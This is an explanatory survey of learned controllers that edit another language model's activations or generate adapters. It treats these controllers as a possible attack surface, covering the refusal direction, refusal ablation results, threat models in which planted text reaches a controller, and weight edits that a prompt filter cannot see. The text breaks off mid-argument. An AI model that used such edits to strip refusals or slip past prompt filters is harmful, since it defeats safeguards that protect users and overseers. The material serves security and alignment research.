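# Learned controllers that edit another model's activations as an attack surface

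## Activations, adapters and who can edit them

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, instead of rewording its instructions or retraining it. Early steering methods needed a separately prepared edit for every behaviour, but researchers have since trained neural networks that produce the edit on request. Such a network, called the controller, takes a steering prompt like "answer in formal English" and outputs a change to a second model, the target model. The target model then responds to the user prompt, which is whatever its user asks. Some controllers change the target model's computation as it runs, and others give it a small set of extra weights. Researchers also call a controller a hypernetwork, because its output serves as parameters or edits for another network.

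Developers train most public language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or building a weapon. Those refusals come from the same internal computation that a controller edits. If a sentence typed into the controller can change another model's activations, it may also change what that model refuses. The effect depends largely on who types the sentence and what counts as a failed refusal.

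### Editing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and its values at a given layer are the token's activation there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the path through the stack as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

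h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream between the attention and MLP steps. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term transforms each token's activation separately. The formula omits some rescaling. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a vector inserted at one layer stays in the sum that every later layer receives, unless a later layer cancels it.

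Steering makes use of this. The basic edit, which Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, write out for each layer and token position, comes down to:

h ← h + αv

The steering vector v points towards some behaviour, and the steering strength α sets how far to push the activations in that direction. A negative α pushes them the opposite way. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the code that adds the vector restores the original model at the next request. Vogels and colleagues point out that a large α can push activations outside the range that normally goes with the behaviour, which may make the text incoherent.

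Researchers usually compute v by subtraction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, took pairs of texts that were identical up to a final answer letter, where one letter expressed a trait and the other its opposite. They recorded the activations at that letter and averaged the differences. The arithmetic takes little compute, but somebody has to collect new pairs for each trait. To compare steering methods, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, generated 72 contrasting pairs for each of 500 concepts. Other methods train the vector, which requires a training run for each trait.

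The builder of a controller does a large amount of training once, in advance, so each later request takes the user very little work. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller on as many as about 16,000 steering prompts while keeping the target model's weights frozen. The trained controller can read a steering prompt that wasn't in its training data and output a vector for it, with no examples or further training.

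A learned controller lowers the skill that misuse requires. Weakening refusals with a hand-made vector means assembling examples that isolate refusal and running code on them, whereas a controller's user only has to describe in words what to weaken. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting edit works.

### Adapters

A controller can also output weights. The common form is an adapter built by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2022. Take one of the target model's weight matrices, W. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

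W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where the rank r is much smaller than m or n. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter holds about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. This makes it feasible for another network to generate an adapter.

For an input x, the adapted matrix computes Wx + B(Ax). An adapter therefore also shifts activations, but the shift depends on x, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same v for every input. Some controllers fall in between because they also read the user prompt and compute a new vector for each prompt.

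The two kinds of edit also differ in how long they last. An adapter applies while it is loaded. Its owner can unload it, or permanently add BA to W and save the result as an ordinary model file, which anyone can copy and run without steering software. An activation edit leaves no such file, and checking the target model's weights would not reveal it even while it was running.

### Refusal training

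A model that has only learned to predict text will answer many harmful requests. Refusal training teaches it to decline them. In the simplest version, described in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), developers mix ordinary instructions and answers with harmful requests paired with refusals, and train the model to reproduce the target answers token by token. The paper cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that a mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to roughly 95% of harmful prompts. Developers can also use preference training, which gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request and teaches it to favour the preferred one.

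*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares several refusal-training methods on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Before any refusal training, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 72.1% of a set of harmful requests, some of them disguised. Training on refusals reduced this to 31.0%, adding written-out reasoning before each decision reduced it to 7.9%, and preference training reduced it to 0.0%. But the preference-trained model also refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 0.4%. The reasoning version refused only 0.8% of these harmless requests on Gemma-2-9B, but 42.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. The preference method also used a different selection of training data, so the method alone may not explain its lower rate of harmful answers. These were academic experiments on fairly small models, and the figures are best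 read as an illustration of refusal training's benefits and drawbacks.

None of these methods is designed to delete what the model knows. Li and colleagues describe the unsafe capabilities as suppressed rather than erased, which is why an activation edit can bring them back. Activations for refused and answered requests differ along what researchers call the refusal direction, and an edit can push activations along it.

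### Scoring refusals

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model answers. The judge that marks each response may be another language model or a simple list of refusal phrases, in which case any response that contains none of the phrases counts as an answer. The companion measure is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Two common test sets for it are XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests of similar form, and OR-Bench, which collects harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones.

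Judging whether steering has made a model safer requires both its false-refusal rate and its harmful-compliance rate. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed under 1% on both. So a steered model can refuse more often without becoming safer, or stop refusing harmless requests without becoming dangerous.

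The choice of judge matters a great deal, and more for harm than for refusal. Hasan and Biswas found that their two judge models largely agreed on what counted as a false refusal but often disagreed about harmful compliance. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, got success rates from 6% to 88% for a single attack method by swapping the judge model. (Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the spread is not purely a scoring effect.)

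Steering can also make phrase matching unreliable, because a strong edit can turn the output into gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text had a coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompted text. Davis and colleagues found that, on responses people had already labelled, phrase matching counted every incoherent answer as a successful attack, while language-model judges given a plain yes-or-no question classified all of them correctly.

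That perfect score overstates how accurate the plain judges are. Two of the three marked most responses as failures, including 74% and 82% of the substantive harmful answers. The third missed only 30% of those answers, but it marked 38% of generic refusals as successes. All three judges were small models, and larger ones may do better.

Scoring methods can disagree widely when somebody has edited the model's internals. Davis and colleagues also scored a Qwen model after a tool had removed the refusal direction from its weights. Phrase matching put the attack success rate at 88%, a judge with a detailed rubric at 40% and a plain judge at 12%. Given how each method errs, the true rate could lie almost anywhere between 12% and 88%.

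According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), evaluations of steered models concentrate on harmfulness and refusal rates and largely neglect coherence. However, Li and colleagues gave their judge a separate label for incomprehensible responses, and Yang and colleagues, whose comparison includes controllers, scored fluency separately. In their safety test, Yang and colleagues capped each response at 150 tokens, so the judge saw how an answer began but not always whether it had any substance.

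### Three kinds of access

The risk a controller poses depends on what the person using it can see and change, and on how often they can try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so 90 attempts at p = 1% give a chance of about 60% (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, with no attack. Half of the requests got at least one harmful answer according to a language-model judge, and all of them did according to phrase matching, though some of the outputs that phrase matching counted were incoherent.

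In the open-weights setting, the user has a copy of the target model's weights. They can see every activation and compare the output with and without an edit. They can change the edit's layer and strength, the model's weights and the controller itself, and they can choose whether to filter the output. They can try as often as their hardware allows, and nobody else sees the failed attempts. HyperSteer in its published form belongs here because it needs access to the model's internals, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. But a user with the weights can also remove refusals in other ways, including ordinary fine-tuning. A controller therefore matters in this setting only as far as it adds to what its user could already do, for example by saving time or requiring less expertise.

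In the hosted setting, a provider runs both networks and offers customers a text box for the steering prompt. The customer sees the target model's replies, and perhaps a description of the edit, but no activations. The customer can reword the steering prompt and the user prompt, and possibly adjust the edit's strength within the provider's limits. Repeated attempts cost money and run into rate limits, and the provider logs each one. The provider can also screen both prompts and the reply, and can close an account. A controller adds more to what the customer can do here than in the open-weights setting, because the customer has no other way to edit the model's internals.

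In the outsider setting, the attacker has no account with either network. An operator runs the controller and feeds it text the outsider wrote, such as a web page, an uploaded document or a character description from a public library. The outsider can change only that text, not the user prompt or how the operator's software processes the text before it reaches the controller. The outsider often can't see the result, and each further attempt requires planting new text and waiting for the system to pick it up.

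An outsider who can only plant text for the controller to read is in the weakest position. But if both the controller and the target model can be downloaded, the outsider can test attacks on a private copy, with all the freedom of the open-weights setting, and plant only the version that worked. The person affected is also someone else, who may not know that the text reached a controller. Even without an attacker, a controller could treat a document written for another purpose as a request and make an edit that nobody wanted.

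## How a controller turns a sentence into an edit

What any of these people can do depends on how well a controller turns text into an edit, especially when the text is unlike anything in its training data. Researchers have tried several controller designs.

### HyperSteer

HyperSteer's controller is itself a language model. Sun and colleagues took a second copy of the target model, cut off its last few layers and trained what was left to produce steering vectors. Their target models were the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, an open-weight family from Google. An edit takes four steps:

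1. The target model processes the user prompt, such as a request to explain how to sort a list of numbers, and the software saves its activations at the layer where the edit will go.
2. The controller processes the steering prompt, for example an instruction to answer in C++ syntax. In each of its layers, self-attention combines information from the different words of the steering prompt, and cross-attention brings in information from the saved activations.
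3. A small network converts the controller's final activation at the last token of the steering prompt into one vector, Δ.
4. The software adds Δ to the target model's activation at every token position, and the target model carries on from there.

In cross-attention, each position in one sequence computes a query, and each position in the other supplies a key and a value. Each query receives an average of the values, weighted towards those whose keys match it best. HyperSteer computes the queries from the steering prompt and the keys and values from the target model's activations, so Δ depends on both the steering prompt and the target model's input. The same steering prompt gives a somewhat different vector for a recipe question than for a maths question, although Sun and colleagues found that vectors for one steering prompt stayed closely aligned.

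Nobody has to tell the controller what the right vector is. For each pair of steering prompt s and user prompt x, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a response y that worked in the requested concept. The controller then learned to make the steered target model produce that response:

L = −Σ_i log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}, x; h + Δ(s, x))

This is the standard language-modelling loss. It is large when the steered target model gives a low probability to the next token of the written response. The training software traces the error back through the target model and adjusts the controller to reduce it. The full training set has 72 user prompts for each of about 16,000 steering prompts, or over a million examples. Sun and colleagues also tried training a controller to copy vectors found by an older method, and it did about as well as one trained with the language-modelling loss.

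The controller has three versions, which differ in how they use the user prompt. The no-context version takes only the steering prompt as input, so it produces the same vector for every user prompt. The in-context version also takes the user prompt, appended as text to the steering prompt. The cross-attention version follows the four steps above and performed best at every training set size.

### FLAS

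HyperSteer adds the same vector at every token, in one go. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, suspected that this was too crude and built FLAS (flow-based activation steering), which moves each activation along a path. It learns a velocity field, v(h, t, c), a function that takes the current activation h, the time t and a description of the concept c, and returns the direction and speed at which the activation should move. A wind map does something similar for a balloon. The edit starts from the original activation and follows the field for a flow time T:

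dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

A computer can't follow the field continuously, so FLAS uses Euler's method. It divides T into N equal steps and recomputes the velocity before each one:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

Jin and colleagues used three steps. If v were always the same vector δ, the steps would add up to h + Tδ, which is ordinary steering with strength T. Because v can change along the way, the path can bend. In their measurements, the paths for different concepts started in a common direction and then turned towards separate regions.

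The flow time, T, controls the strength of the edit. Jin and colleagues picked T at random for each training example so that the field would give sensible directions over a range of strengths. A user can then make the edit stronger or weaker without retraining.

A single transformer-style block, called a FlowBlock, computes the velocity. The target model's first two layers, kept frozen, encode the description. Cross-attention runs in the opposite direction from HyperSteer's, with the target model's activations supplying the queries and the description supplying the keys and values, so each token gets its own shift. The average cosine similarity between shifts at different positions was 0.294, compared with exactly 1 for a fixed vector. The training loss is HyperSteer's language-modelling loss plus a penalty for shifting activations in the same direction for different concepts.

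FLAS is much smaller than HyperSteer, whose controllers are about as large as their target models. FLAS has 97.6 million trainable parameters for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 255 million for the 9-billion-parameter one. But FLAS has to run again for every token the target model generates, so generation took about 1.5 times as long on the smaller model. HyperSteer runs only once per request, so processing the prompt took 3.5 times as long, but it added almost no time after that.

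### UniSteer

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also learns a velocity field. HyperSteer and FLAS learn from the text that the steered model should write, but UniSteer learns which activations normally go with which descriptions and doesn't use the target model's output during training.

To build the training set, Shi and colleagues ran texts through a frozen target model and recorded its activations, pairing each with a description such as "Be helpful". They then applied flow matching, a technique from image generation. It mixes a recorded activation a_1 with random noise a_0:

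a_t = (1 − t)a_0 + t·a_1

The controller receives the mixture of noise a_0 and real activation a_1, along with the time t and the description. It is trained to predict a_1 − a_0, the direction from the noise to the real activation, with squared error as the loss. Following its predictions from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into an activation that matches the description, and following them in reverse turns an activation back towards noise.

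An edit uses both directions. UniSteer takes the target model's current activation and runs it partway back towards noise under a source description. It then runs the result forward again under a target description, and puts the new activation in place of the old one. If F stands for following the field between two times, the whole operation is:

a_edit = F_{τ→1}( F_{1→τ}(a; source); target ), where τ = 1 − λ

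The edit strength λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the activation goes all the way to noise, so the controller rebuilds it from scratch. If the two descriptions were identical, moving the activation toward noise and back would roughly restore the original. The edit comes from the difference between the descriptions, and the result keeps whatever the partial move toward noise didn't erase.

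The round trip can also classify text. Shi and colleagues ran each text's activations back and forth under "toxic" and "non-toxic" descriptions, then chose the description that reproduced the original activations more closely. This correctly labeled 80% to 85% of texts in ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, depending on the target model.

UniSteer also learned from a wider range of requests than HyperSteer and FLAS, which learned from descriptions of topics and text features. Its roughly 270,000 examples include such descriptions, formatting rules, data on helpful and harmless behaviour, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and character traits such as "evil", which UniSteer could induce in tests.

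### Scores on unseen concepts

The usual test for these controllers is AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025. It measures whether a method can work a given concept into answers to unrelated questions. GPT-4o-mini marks each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how well it relates to the question (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

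score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is the harmonic mean of the marks, so it is zero if any mark is zero. The maximum is 2. An ordinary average would give 1.33 to an answer that ignored the concept but was otherwise perfect.

For example, Jin and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma how to look after a wooden table while steering it towards numbers and their formatting. The steered answer numbered its steps and suggested intervals in weeks and months for oiling and polishing. It got marks of 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. The unsteered answer was just as relevant and fluent but scored 0, because it didn't express the concept.

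The table gives average scores. The controllers were trained on the "seen" concepts, with different user prompts, but not on the "unseen" ones. ReFT-r1 is an older method that trains a separate steering vector for each concept, so it has no scores for unseen concepts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen | Gemma-2-2B, unseen | Gemma-2-9B, seen | Gemma-2-9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
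| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer performs worse than prompting on unseen concepts, but better than ReFT-r1 does on concepts it was individually trained on. The comparison with ReFT-r1 matters more for misuse, because it means that a sentence typed into a controller can work better than a vector built for the purpose.

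FLAS clearly beats prompting on the smaller model, but leads by only 0.022 on the larger one. Jin and colleagues estimate that the choice of 100 test concepts can shift a score on the smaller model by about 0.038 either way, so the lead on the larger model may be due to chance. They also copied the other methods' figures from earlier papers and had to draw their own set of unseen concepts, because the original list wasn't public. On the other hand, they used one flow time throughout, whereas most earlier methods pick the best strength for each concept before testing.

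The scores also show which parts of the designs matter. On unseen concepts with the smaller Gemma, HyperSteer scored 0.608 with cross-attention, 0.480 in its in-context version and 0.373 in its no-context version. So a good edit depends on the user's request as well as the steering prompt. FLAS dropped from 1.015 to 0.837 when it used one step instead of three. It dropped to 0.109 when Jin and colleagues disabled the cross-attention that carries the description, which confirms that the description determines the edit.

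HyperSteer and FLAS both improve when trained on more concepts. Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets ranging from 10 steering prompts to about 16,000, and found that multiplying the number of prompts by a fixed factor raised the score on unseen prompts by a roughly constant amount. FLAS overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and was still improving at 16,000.

UniSteer scored 0.36 on Llama-3.2-1B, 0.74 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.68 on Qwen2.5-7B. These scores shouldn't be compared directly, because the target models differ, the test covered only ten concepts, and Shi and colleagues tuned the settings for each model. They also included AxBench concept data in the training mixture, so the scores don't show how well UniSteer handles concepts it wasn't trained on.

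AxBench's "unseen" concepts are new only in a narrow sense. Like the training concepts, they are labels for features that researchers had found inside Gemma, such as "references to legal terminology" or "occurrences of mathematical symbols", and steering succeeds when the model's output mentions the concept. A steering prompt about when to refuse requires a different kind of change. High AxBench scores make it plausible that a controller could follow such a prompt, but they aren't evidence that it does.

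The judge also adds some noise. AxBench reports that when five people rated a sample of steered answers, the correlation between the judge's ratings and theirs was 0.58, about the same as between one person and another (0.57). This is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of answers, but not for trusting any single rating.

### Side effects

AxBench's score covers relevance and fluency but not how steering affects the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues used their SteerScope evaluation suite to measure these effects for 23 methods, 19 of which edit activations. They tracked eleven side effects, including losses in general knowledge, maths, instruction following and truthfulness, changes in social bias, and two measures of refusal. They expressed each as a share of its scale and averaged the results.

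Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage on average. Methods with trained edits had the best trade-offs between expression and damage, and damage generally grew with steering strength. One of the best methods, A-PSR, raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 on the larger Gemma, with damage averaging 12% of the scale across the eleven measures.

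An average like this depends on how much weight each measure gets, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both strength and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

Several activation edits express a concept more strongly than prompting does. On a set of 50 concepts with English questions, the larger Gemma's concept expression rose by 1.25 points with HyperSteer and 1.15 with FLAS, compared with 1.08 with prompting. But relevance to the question fell by 0.44 and 0.41 points respectively, compared with 0.04 with prompting, so prompting had the higher combined score.

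Some of these side effects hardly matter to an attacker trying to bypass refusals. A model that has got worse at maths may still write a phishing email. Lost relevance and fluency matter more, because an answer that doesn't address the request is of little use. A comparison that counts all eleven side effects equally is therefore a good guide for a developer choosing a steering method, but it is less useful for estimating what an attacker would gain.

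The controllers also transferred to other languages less well than prompting did. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the larger Gemma model, prompting kept 95% of its improvement in the combined score, HyperSteer 76% and FLAS 70%. On the smaller one, the figures were 100%, 57% and 43%. HyperSteer's answers expressed the concept about as strongly as in English but were less relevant and less fluent, while FLAS's answers on the smaller model expressed the concept less strongly.

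FLAS looks worse in these results than in its own paper, and differences in training probably explain much of the gap. Sun, Jin and their colleagues trained on about 16,000 concepts, with example answers from GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues trained every method on 500 concepts, with example answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, and tested on the same 500. In Jin and colleagues' scaling test, a FLAS controller trained on 500 concepts also scored below prompting. The HyperSteer controller in SteerScope was also smaller, with four layers instead of 22 or 34.

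SteerScope compares methods fairly when each has the same modest amount of data, but its main tests provide little evidence about unseen concepts. The original papers do test unseen concepts, using far more training data, but they measure few side effects. Nobody has yet run SteerScope's full set of side-effect measures on controllers trained with the larger set. That comparison would be the most useful one for judging what a well-trained controller can do.

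### Controllers that write adapters

The idea of generating weights from a description is older than today's chatbots. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) introduced HYPTER, a hypernetwork that read a task description and produced small extra layers to insert into a language model. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, applied the same approach to LoRA adapters. *PRISP* (2026), a paper on personalising models, gives the mapping in one line:

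{(A_1, B_1), …, (A_L, B_L)} = H(t)

Here t is a plain-language task description, H is the controller, and A_l and B_l make up the adapter for layer l. The controller is a fairly simple network that takes a numerical representation of the description and markers for the layer and weight matrix to be changed, then produces the matching pair of thin matrices. Changing the markers produces the other matrices in the adapter.

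In their conference slides, Charakorn and colleagues describe two ways to train the controller. In the first, it learns to reproduce existing adapters made by ordinary fine-tuning. In the second, the adapters it generates are attached to the target model and it trains on examples of the task, much as HyperSteer does with vectors. Controllers trained the second way did better on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks increased, the same pattern as for HyperSteer and FLAS.

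Text-to-LoRA starts from a short description of a task. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a whole document, so that a model can answer questions about it without having it in the prompt. The frozen target model processes the document, and the software saves its activations at every layer. A controller with 309 million parameters then uses cross-attention to condense these activations into a fixed number of vectors per layer, however long the document is. These vectors become the rows of A and the columns of B. For a long document, the controller makes an adapter for each section and joins them into one adapter of higher rank.

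The training objective compares the target model with itself. One copy has the document c in its prompt, and the other has only the generated adapter H(c):

minimise KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x) )

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The loss is lowest when the adapted model, given only the question x, assigns the same probabilities to answers as the original model does when given both the document and x.

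On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the performance of a model that could see the passage, and the controller produced the adapter in less than a second. In a simpler test, the controller had to store a four-digit number hidden in filler text. It had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but its accuracy stayed close to perfect on texts of up to about 40,000 tokens.

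This objective doesn't distinguish facts from instructions. If a text would change the target model's behaviour when placed in the prompt, the controller learns to reproduce that change through the weights. Charakorn and colleagues suggest safety instructions as good candidates, since developers want them to apply all the time. A controller could in principle encode an unsafe instruction the same way, and a filter that checks the target model's prompt wouldn't detect it.

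Doc-to-LoRA's objective also limits what its adapters can do, because they imitate the target model itself, which has had refusal training. If the target model refuses a request even with the document in its prompt, a perfect copy of its behaviour would refuse too. An adapter should therefore undo refusals only where the same text in the prompt would have done so, or where the copy is imperfect. HyperSteer and FLAS don't have this limit, because they learn from answers that another model wrote.

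Later work uses these controllers in agents, systems in which a language model takes actions over many steps. *LatentSkill* (2026) turns written instructions for a type of task into an adapter for Qwen3-8B. Its controller trained first on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, then on records of successful work by a stronger model. On unseen household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the agent succeeded 69.4% of the time with the adapter and 56.0% with the same instructions in its prompt.

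In *vSFT* (2026), Wen, Chen and colleagues update the adapter while the agent works. After each failed attempt, a supervisor model writes feedback, and the controller turns it into a new adapter for the next attempt. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, this had an 18.2% higher success rate than putting the feedback in the prompt. The researchers note that agents often fail to follow feedback in their prompts, and that the same feedback guided them better as weights. If that holds more widely, text that reaches a controller could have more influence than the same text in a prompt. A model's weights can also change several times during one task, based on text that no person has read.

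### Reach, cost and access

A controller is hard to test for security because nobody can list its possible edits in advance. A provider that offers twenty fixed steering vectors can test how each one affects refusals. But a controller produces an edit for any sentence, and the evidence from concepts it wasn't trained on suggests that many of those edits will work. The provider can only test a sample of them, and training the controller on harmless-sounding concepts doesn't guarantee harmless edits.

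Training a controller is within reach of a small research group. Sun and colleagues did each HyperSteer training run on a single A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, and Shi and colleagues used two GPUs for UniSteer. LatentSkill needed eight newer ones. Sun and colleagues also compared how much computation HyperSteer and ReFT-r1 needed per concept to reach the same quality of result. ReFT-r1 took about 666 trillion operations for each vector. HyperSteer's figure fell towards 88 trillion as the number of concepts grew, and by their fitted curve it drops below ReFT-r1's at around 280 concepts. An attacker who wants only one edit would therefore use less computation by training a single vector. A controller makes sense for someone who wants many edits, or who can download a controller that is already trained.

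FLAS's small size makes it easy to store and share, but it seems to need more examples than HyperSteer to work well. Yang and colleagues found that with only 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, HyperSteer still improved the larger Gemma's combined score by 0.71, while FLAS improved it by only 0.17.

The strongest restriction is that a controller works with only one target model. Its output has to match the length of that model's activations and what the numbers in them mean, which both vary between models. Sun, Jin, Shi and their colleagues all trained a separate controller for each target. Training HyperSteer and FLAS requires tracing errors back through the target model, and training UniSteer requires recordings of its activations. Using any of the three requires changing activations while the model runs, and using an adapter generator requires permission to load new weights.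 If customers can reach a model only through a text interface, only the provider can therefore build or attach a controller.

An attacker needs little more than another training run to get around this restriction on an open-weight model. Jin and colleagues moved FLAS from Gemma to Qwen3-4B, a model from a different developer, by adapting the controller's architecture and retraining it. They reused the concept descriptions from Gemma's features, and the new controller scored 0.960 on unseen concepts, close to the original's 1.015.

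## Why an activation edit can weaken refusal

Edits by HyperSteer or FLAS might weaken refusal, depending on how the target model represents it internally, even though neither was trained to switch off refusals. Most explanations build on a 2024 finding that a single direction in activation space controls much of refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the average activation over 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. They did this at many points in the model and kept the difference that worked best on a separate set of requests. That difference, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction r. The projection h·r measures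 how far an activation h lies along r.

A difference between averages doesn't prove that r causes refusals, so Arditi and colleagues tested it both ways. They first deleted r from every activation:

h ← h − (h·r)r

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests without this edit, but answered many of them with it. The researchers then added the vector while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused and replied that yoga could be dangerous.

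Arditi and colleagues also built the deletion into the models' weights, which is mathematically equivalent to deleting it from the activations. They measured attack success rates on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The system prompt in the table is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Unedited | r deleted, default system prompt | r deleted, no system prompt |
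|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Llama-2's default system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, and with that prompt the model kept most of its refusals even without r. Qwen's is a single line with no mention of safety. But the Llama-2 prompt made little difference when the researchers gave it to Qwen, so its wording alone doesn't explain the gap between the models. In the hosted setting, the provider writes the system prompt and the customer can't remove it, so an edit against r may weaken refusal less there than on a private copy.

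The deletion did little other damage, lowering scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, where Llama-3 70B dropped from 61.8 to 59.5. Some of the test's questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics models learn to refuse.

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, and they are unsure whether r represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger". Their models are now old, but the method is still in use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the same two-way check. The edit doesn't always eliminate refusal. In a replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), deleting one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

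### More than one direction

The averaging method produces only one direction at a time. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used training to search for any direction that passed both of Arditi and colleagues' tests. They found cones of such directions. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basis directions with no negative weights, and nearly any mixture worked as a refusal direction. Every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the mixtures failed as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

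Directions at right angles to each other might still be parts of one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one refusal direction, a second one at right angles to it also weakened in later layers. They therefore searched for directions unaffected by each other's deletion at every layer, and found several. On the smallest Gemma model, deleting enough of these together weakened refusals more than deleting the standard direction did. This is good evidence for separate mechanisms, although the researchers trained all the directions on the same target answers.

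Refusals also differ by reason. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with crimes, declining to give professional advice and pointing out that a question is incomplete. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. But adding any of them had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The style of the refusal varied, with some directions producing moral objections and others short expressions of confusion.

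Deleting directions gave less uniform results. On Gemma, deleting a direction computed from a single kind of refusal turned at most 14.1% of refusals into answers, whereas deleting one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. On Qwen, deleting any one of three single-kind directions turned 48% to 74%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core but also have more specialised features. This would explain why one direction looked sufficient in 2024.

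Recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. According to *HARC* (2026), the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B are more alike in some layers than in others. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed its refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 models before and after their final training. It suggests that attention steps already carry information about harmfulness before any refusal training, and that in the trained models it is mainly the MLP steps that turn this information into refusal. An edit could therefore weaken refusal by disturbing the input to those MLP steps, without touching the refusal direction at the edited layer.

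The revision makes little practical difference to an attacker, since editing along a single well-chosen direction still removes most refusals in many models. It matters more to someone checking whether an edit is safe, because an edit at right angles to the standard refusal direction may still shift activations against another refusal direction.

### The overlap argument

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever h·r is above some threshold. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, use a threshold of this kind to explain how steering for a harmless purpose can make a model less safe. Adding a steering vector changes the projection to:

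(h + αv)·r = h·r + α(v·r)

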